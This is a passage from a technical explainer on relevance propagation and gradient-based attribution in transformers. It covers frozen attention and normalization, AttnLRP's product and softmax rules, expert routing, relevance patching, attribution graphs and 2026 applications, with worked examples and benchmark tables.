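| Product 2 × 3, second factor as gate | 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| Attention over two tokens | 0.5 | 0.956 − 0.044 = 0.912 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 |

In the attention example, the tokens have the values 1 and −1, and each token's score is 0.55 times its value. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Raising the first token's value also raises its weight, and the gradient includes both effects.

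Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive the general formulas. For LayerNorm, the total relevance passed back is the incoming total multiplied by

1 − Var[x] / (Var[x] + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only about a millionth of the relevance survives. For attention, the error depends on the covariance between the scores and the values, which is rarely zero because both come from the same tokens. In a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sums of gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they should have matched.

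### Freezing attention and normalization

Ali and colleagues' remedy is to fix the gates:

1. Run the network and keep the attention weights and the normalization denominators it computes.
2. Treat them as constants, which makes attention and normalization linear.
3. Compute gradient times input for the resulting function.

For attention, this amounts to the basic relevance rule with the attention weights in place of ordinary weights:

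R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

The change takes one line of code per layer, and the backward pass is at least as fast as before. The input contributions then add up to nearly the output, and Ali and colleagues attribute the small gaps to biases.

They tested the rankings by insertion, restoring the highest-ranked tokens first, so a higher score is better. On short film reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised the score to 0.855, freezing only the normalization raised it to 0.907, and freezing both raised it to 0.908. On longer reviews, freezing only the attention weights lowered the score slightly, from 0.920 to 0.911.

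Most of the benefit therefore came from freezing the normalization denominator, the less controversial half of the remedy. The denominator rescales all of a vector's components equally, whereas attention weights select which tokens a head reads. Freezing the attention weights assigns no relevance to the query or to a key's role in attracting attention.

### Passing relevance through the softmax

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) keeps normalization frozen but also propagates relevance through the attention weights, which requires one rule for products and another for the softmax.

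The usual relevance rule treats one factor of a product as a constant weight and gives all the relevance to the other. Applying it to both factors doubles the total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues instead give each of N factors 1/N of the relevance. This is also the Shapley value with a reference of zero, since removing any factor makes the product zero. In attention, half of each term's relevance goes to the value xᵢ and half to the weight pᵢⱼ.

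For a softmax that turns scores sᵢ into weights pᵢ, the rule is

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ Σₖ R(pₖ))

Achtibat and colleagues derive their softmax rule from a Taylor expansion at the actual scores, and the expansion's constant term absorbs some relevance. They defend the constant by noting that a softmax gives every token an equal weight even when all scores are zero. When they forced the softmax to conserve all relevance, the values in one example grew to around 10¹⁵, compared with a range of −4 to 4 under their own rule.

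In the two-token example with a fixed query, the values receive 0.375 and −0.125, and each score receives 0.103. The attributions are therefore 0.478 and −0.022, half of what gradient times input gave, and the constant receives the remaining 0.044 of the output. Freezing gives 0.75 and −0.25, which makes the second token clear evidence against the output. Here the second token is almost irrelevant, because its low score helped the first token get a high weight.

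Achtibat and colleagues also derive the frozen normalization rule from a Taylor expansion, this time at zero. With ε = 10⁻⁶, a LayerNorm's slope at zero is about a thousand times its frozen slope at a variance of 1. The scale cancels out of the rule, but expanding at a point where the layer behaves so differently is a weak justification for it, much like using the root points that Sixt and Landgraf criticized.

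The results for language models are strong. In the table, each LLaMA 2 score is the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant tokens first and one for removing the most relevant first. The other columns give the share of questions where the highest-ranked token was in the marked answer.

| Method | LLaMA 2, next word | LLaMA 2, film reviews | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
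|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.12 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 1.23 | 68% | 10% |
| Frozen attention and normalization | 7.85 | 1.72 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 | 96% | 94% |

Changing the rules one at a time shows where the gains come from. On next-word prediction with LLaMA 2, using the new rules only in attention raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and using them for the multiplied signals in the feed-forward layers raised it to 10.93. Letting relevance reach the gates therefore helped in both attention and the feed-forward layers. The question-answering test is less direct evidence because a model may use words outside the marked answer.

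In vision transformers, however, freezing attention scored 6.06 with the γ rule in the linear layers, close to AttnLRP's 6.19, and Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax there if speed matters. *Playing the Network Backward* also freezes attention. Passing the full gradient through the attention block instead lowered the share of attribution on the object from 0.711 to 0.624. That test compares freezing with the full gradient, not with AttnLRP's rules, and measures only where the attribution falls.

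AttnLRP's accuracy in vision transformers depends on tuning γ. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) also reports that earlier relevance rules for transformers leave out positional encodings, which breaks conservation and loses any relevance due to word order.

### Hard routing between experts

Some language models have several feed-forward networks in a layer, known as experts. A router scores them for each token and uses only the highest-scoring ones. Selecting an expert is also a gate, but the network's output can jump when the router switches experts. The output stays continuous when a ReLU's gate flips because the ReLU's output is zero at that point.

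Gibaru and Nyiri give an example with a single input z. The router uses the expert z + 1 when z is positive and 2z − 1 when z is negative, so the output jumps from −1 to 1 as z passes zero. The gradient doesn't exist at zero, and on either side it doesn't reflect the jump. At z = −0.01 the output is −1.02, and gradient times input attributes −0.02 to z and −1 to the bias. At z = 0.01 the output is 1.01, and it attributes 0.01 to z and 1 to the bias. Moving z by 0.02 therefore changes the output by 2.03, and the change in the bias attribution accounts for 2 of that.

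Integrated gradients also fails. The output rises by 5 from z = −1 to z = 1, from −3 to 2, but the gradient integrates to only 3 over that path. The remaining 2 comes from the jump in the output, which breaks the continuity that completeness relies on.

Gibaru and Nyiri replace the undefined output at z = 0 with the whole range from −1 to 1 and pair it with a matching range of slopes. This keeps the mathematics well defined at the boundary but doesn't determine how much credit z should get for the switch.

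Mixtral, one of the models in the table above, also weights its selected experts with a softmax of their scores. Passing relevance through those weights raised the share of correctly located answers from 78% to 96%, almost as large a gain as that from the new attention rules (50% to 70%). The rule explains how strongly the model weighted each selected expert, but treats the selection as fixed.

### Estimating the effect of an intervention

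Researchers also use backward passes to find which internal components of a language model carry out a task. The direct way to find these components is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every component.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

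estimated effect = (a_patch − a_original) · ∂L/∂a

Here a is the component's activation in each run, and L is the measured output. The formula is exact if L is linear in a. The example network shows how it fails otherwise. In the run on (2, 1), h₃ is 0. Replacing it with 2, its value in the run on (1, 3), raises the output from 5 to 9. The gradient with respect to h₃ is 1, so the formula estimates an increase of only 2. It misses the other 2 because g₂ opens.

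In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ from relevance propagation, defined so that a component's relevance is aρ. They call this relevance patching. In a ReLU network under the basic rule, ρ is the gradient, so relevance patching would give the same estimate of 2. Any improvement in their experiments comes from how they treat the other operations. They used the basic rule for linear layers and held the normalization denominators and smooth gates fixed, but not the attention weights. In models that multiply signals, they split relevance equally between the two factors.

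The main test used 100 pairs of prompts such as "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The second prompt in each pair swapped the two people's roles. The table gives the correlation between estimated and actual patching effects for five of the eight models, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second.

| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
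|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |

Relevance patching was more accurate everywhere except on the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. The gain for feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 was very large. These estimates were compared with the effects of actual interventions, which is better evidence than a relevance map that looks right. But agreement was much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, and a high correlation doesn't rule out estimates that are consistently too large or too small.

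Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks needed ready-made prompt pairs and one-word answers, and that users must choose suitable rules for each architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to remove that last requirement by defining rules for basic mathematical operations instead of whole modules.

Relevance can also help researchers choose which interventions to try. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find a feed-forward unit that mattered when the model Phi-1.5 continued "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". The unit responded to text about cold. When they switched it off and amplified a unit associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store.

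### Attribution graphs

A single feed-forward unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes graphs of units hard to read. Researchers therefore train auxiliary networks to re-express activations as sparse features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 such features accounted for most of the model's performance at matching verbs to their subjects, while it took roughly 1,500 ordinary units to account for half of it.

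*Circuit Tracing* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs on an 18-layer language model. The method goes further by replacing the model's feed-forward layers with a "cross-layer transcoder", a network of sparse, ReLU-like features trained to approximate what those layers compute. According to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the research, the researchers then freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators for the prompt, which makes all interactions between features linear.

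For an active feature t, the pre-activation is then a constant plus a weighted sum over everything upstream:

z_t = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ + constant

The direct contribution of feature s to t is aₛwₛₜ, the same product as in a linear model. The weight wₛₜ combines every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature, including routes through the frozen attention heads. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* computes these direct contributions between the non-zero features, the input tokens and the output scores. It also includes error nodes, which account for what the transcoder fails to reproduce.

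Indirect influence is a sum over paths, as in the active-path sum. Let F be the matrix whose entry Fₛₜ is the fraction of node t's value that comes directly from node s. The entries of F² add up all two-step paths, those of F³ all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

F + F² + F³ + … = (I − F)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because the graph has no loops. If we treat the example network at (2, 1) as such a graph, x₁ has 2/5 of the influence on the output and x₂ has 3/5, which matches gradient times input.

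These graphs can be so large that a program has to prune them, and it may be better to prune using the absolute values of the contributions. Otherwise a node with large positive and negative effects that cancel could look unimportant. In the example network, using absolute values gives x₁ 2/3 of the influence and x₂ 1/3, which reverses their ranking. So even when the direct effects in a graph are exact, we still have to choose how to measure importance over several steps.

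The graph doesn't show why a feature was on or off, or why attention went where it did. The contributions to an active feature add up to its pre-activation, but they don't show which ones could be removed without turning the feature off. Inactive features don't appear at all, so in the example network, h₃ and g₂ would be absent, along with x₁'s role in keeping them inactive. If an attention head copies a name from an earlier sentence, the graph can trace the name's path, but not the features that made the head attend to that name.

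The replacement model is also an imperfect copy of the original. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the research, even the largest transcoder matched the original model's most likely next token on only 50% of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) states that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. Users can check a graph by setting a feature to a new value in *circuit-tracer* and seeing how the output changes.

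### Explaining where attention went

Later work tries to fill in the missing attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns by interactions between features and add these to attribution graphs. The approach is possible because an attention score is a product of a query and a key. If both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

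score = Σₛ Σₜ aₛaₜMₛₜ

where s runs over features at the token doing the reading, t over features at the token it reads from, and Mₛₜ measures how well the two match. A large term might pair "needs a name here" with "is a name". Reporting pairs avoids having to split each product between its factors, as AttnLRP does, but there are many more pairs than features.

Other researchers look for the relevant features in the attention heads themselves. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) identify small sets of directions that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) attributes the attention scores of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B to interpretable query-key features.

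However, explaining a token's attention score doesn't fully explain its attention weight. The softmax makes the weights sum to one, so a token's weight can rise because another token's score fell. As with a closed ReLU gate, dividing up that effect requires a comparison with another input.

### Uses in 2026

Some newer methods use relevance to change what a model does. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) study models that answer questions about images or sound and sometimes describe things that aren't there. Using AttnLRP, they found that these errors often occur when the model relies less on the image or sound and more on the text.

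A method called LIME is unrelated to the linear-fit method of the same name. Each time the model generates a token, it adjusts the keys and values in every layer so that more relevance goes to the image or sound tokens, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. It discards these adjustments before the next token. Computing relevance already involves a gradient, so optimizing it requires second derivatives.

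With LLaVA-1.5-7B, average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture rose from 79.83% to 87.89%. In a captioning test, the share of captions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 52% to 42.7%. Recall, the share of the objects present that the captions mentioned, also fell, from 75.2% to 72%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hallucinations fell and recall rose slightly. These results show that relevance is useful for steering a model. They are weaker evidence that each token's relevance is correct, since a rough measure of reliance on the image might work as well.

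*Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends AttnLRP's product rule to the model's parameters, so every weight receives a relevance score for the next token.

Relevance also helps diagnose models in biology. Besides their simulated gene network, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues examined models that identify types of real blood and brain cells. Relevance picked out the genes biologists use as markers far better than ranking genes by activity did. For blood cell subtypes, it matched the known markers more closely when the prediction was correct, so a poor match could be a sign that the prediction is wrong.

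Some of the models received a cell's genes as a list ordered from most to least active, and relevance was concentrated at the start of the list. These models may have relied on a gene's position in the list, or the most active genes may be the most informative. The relevance scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.
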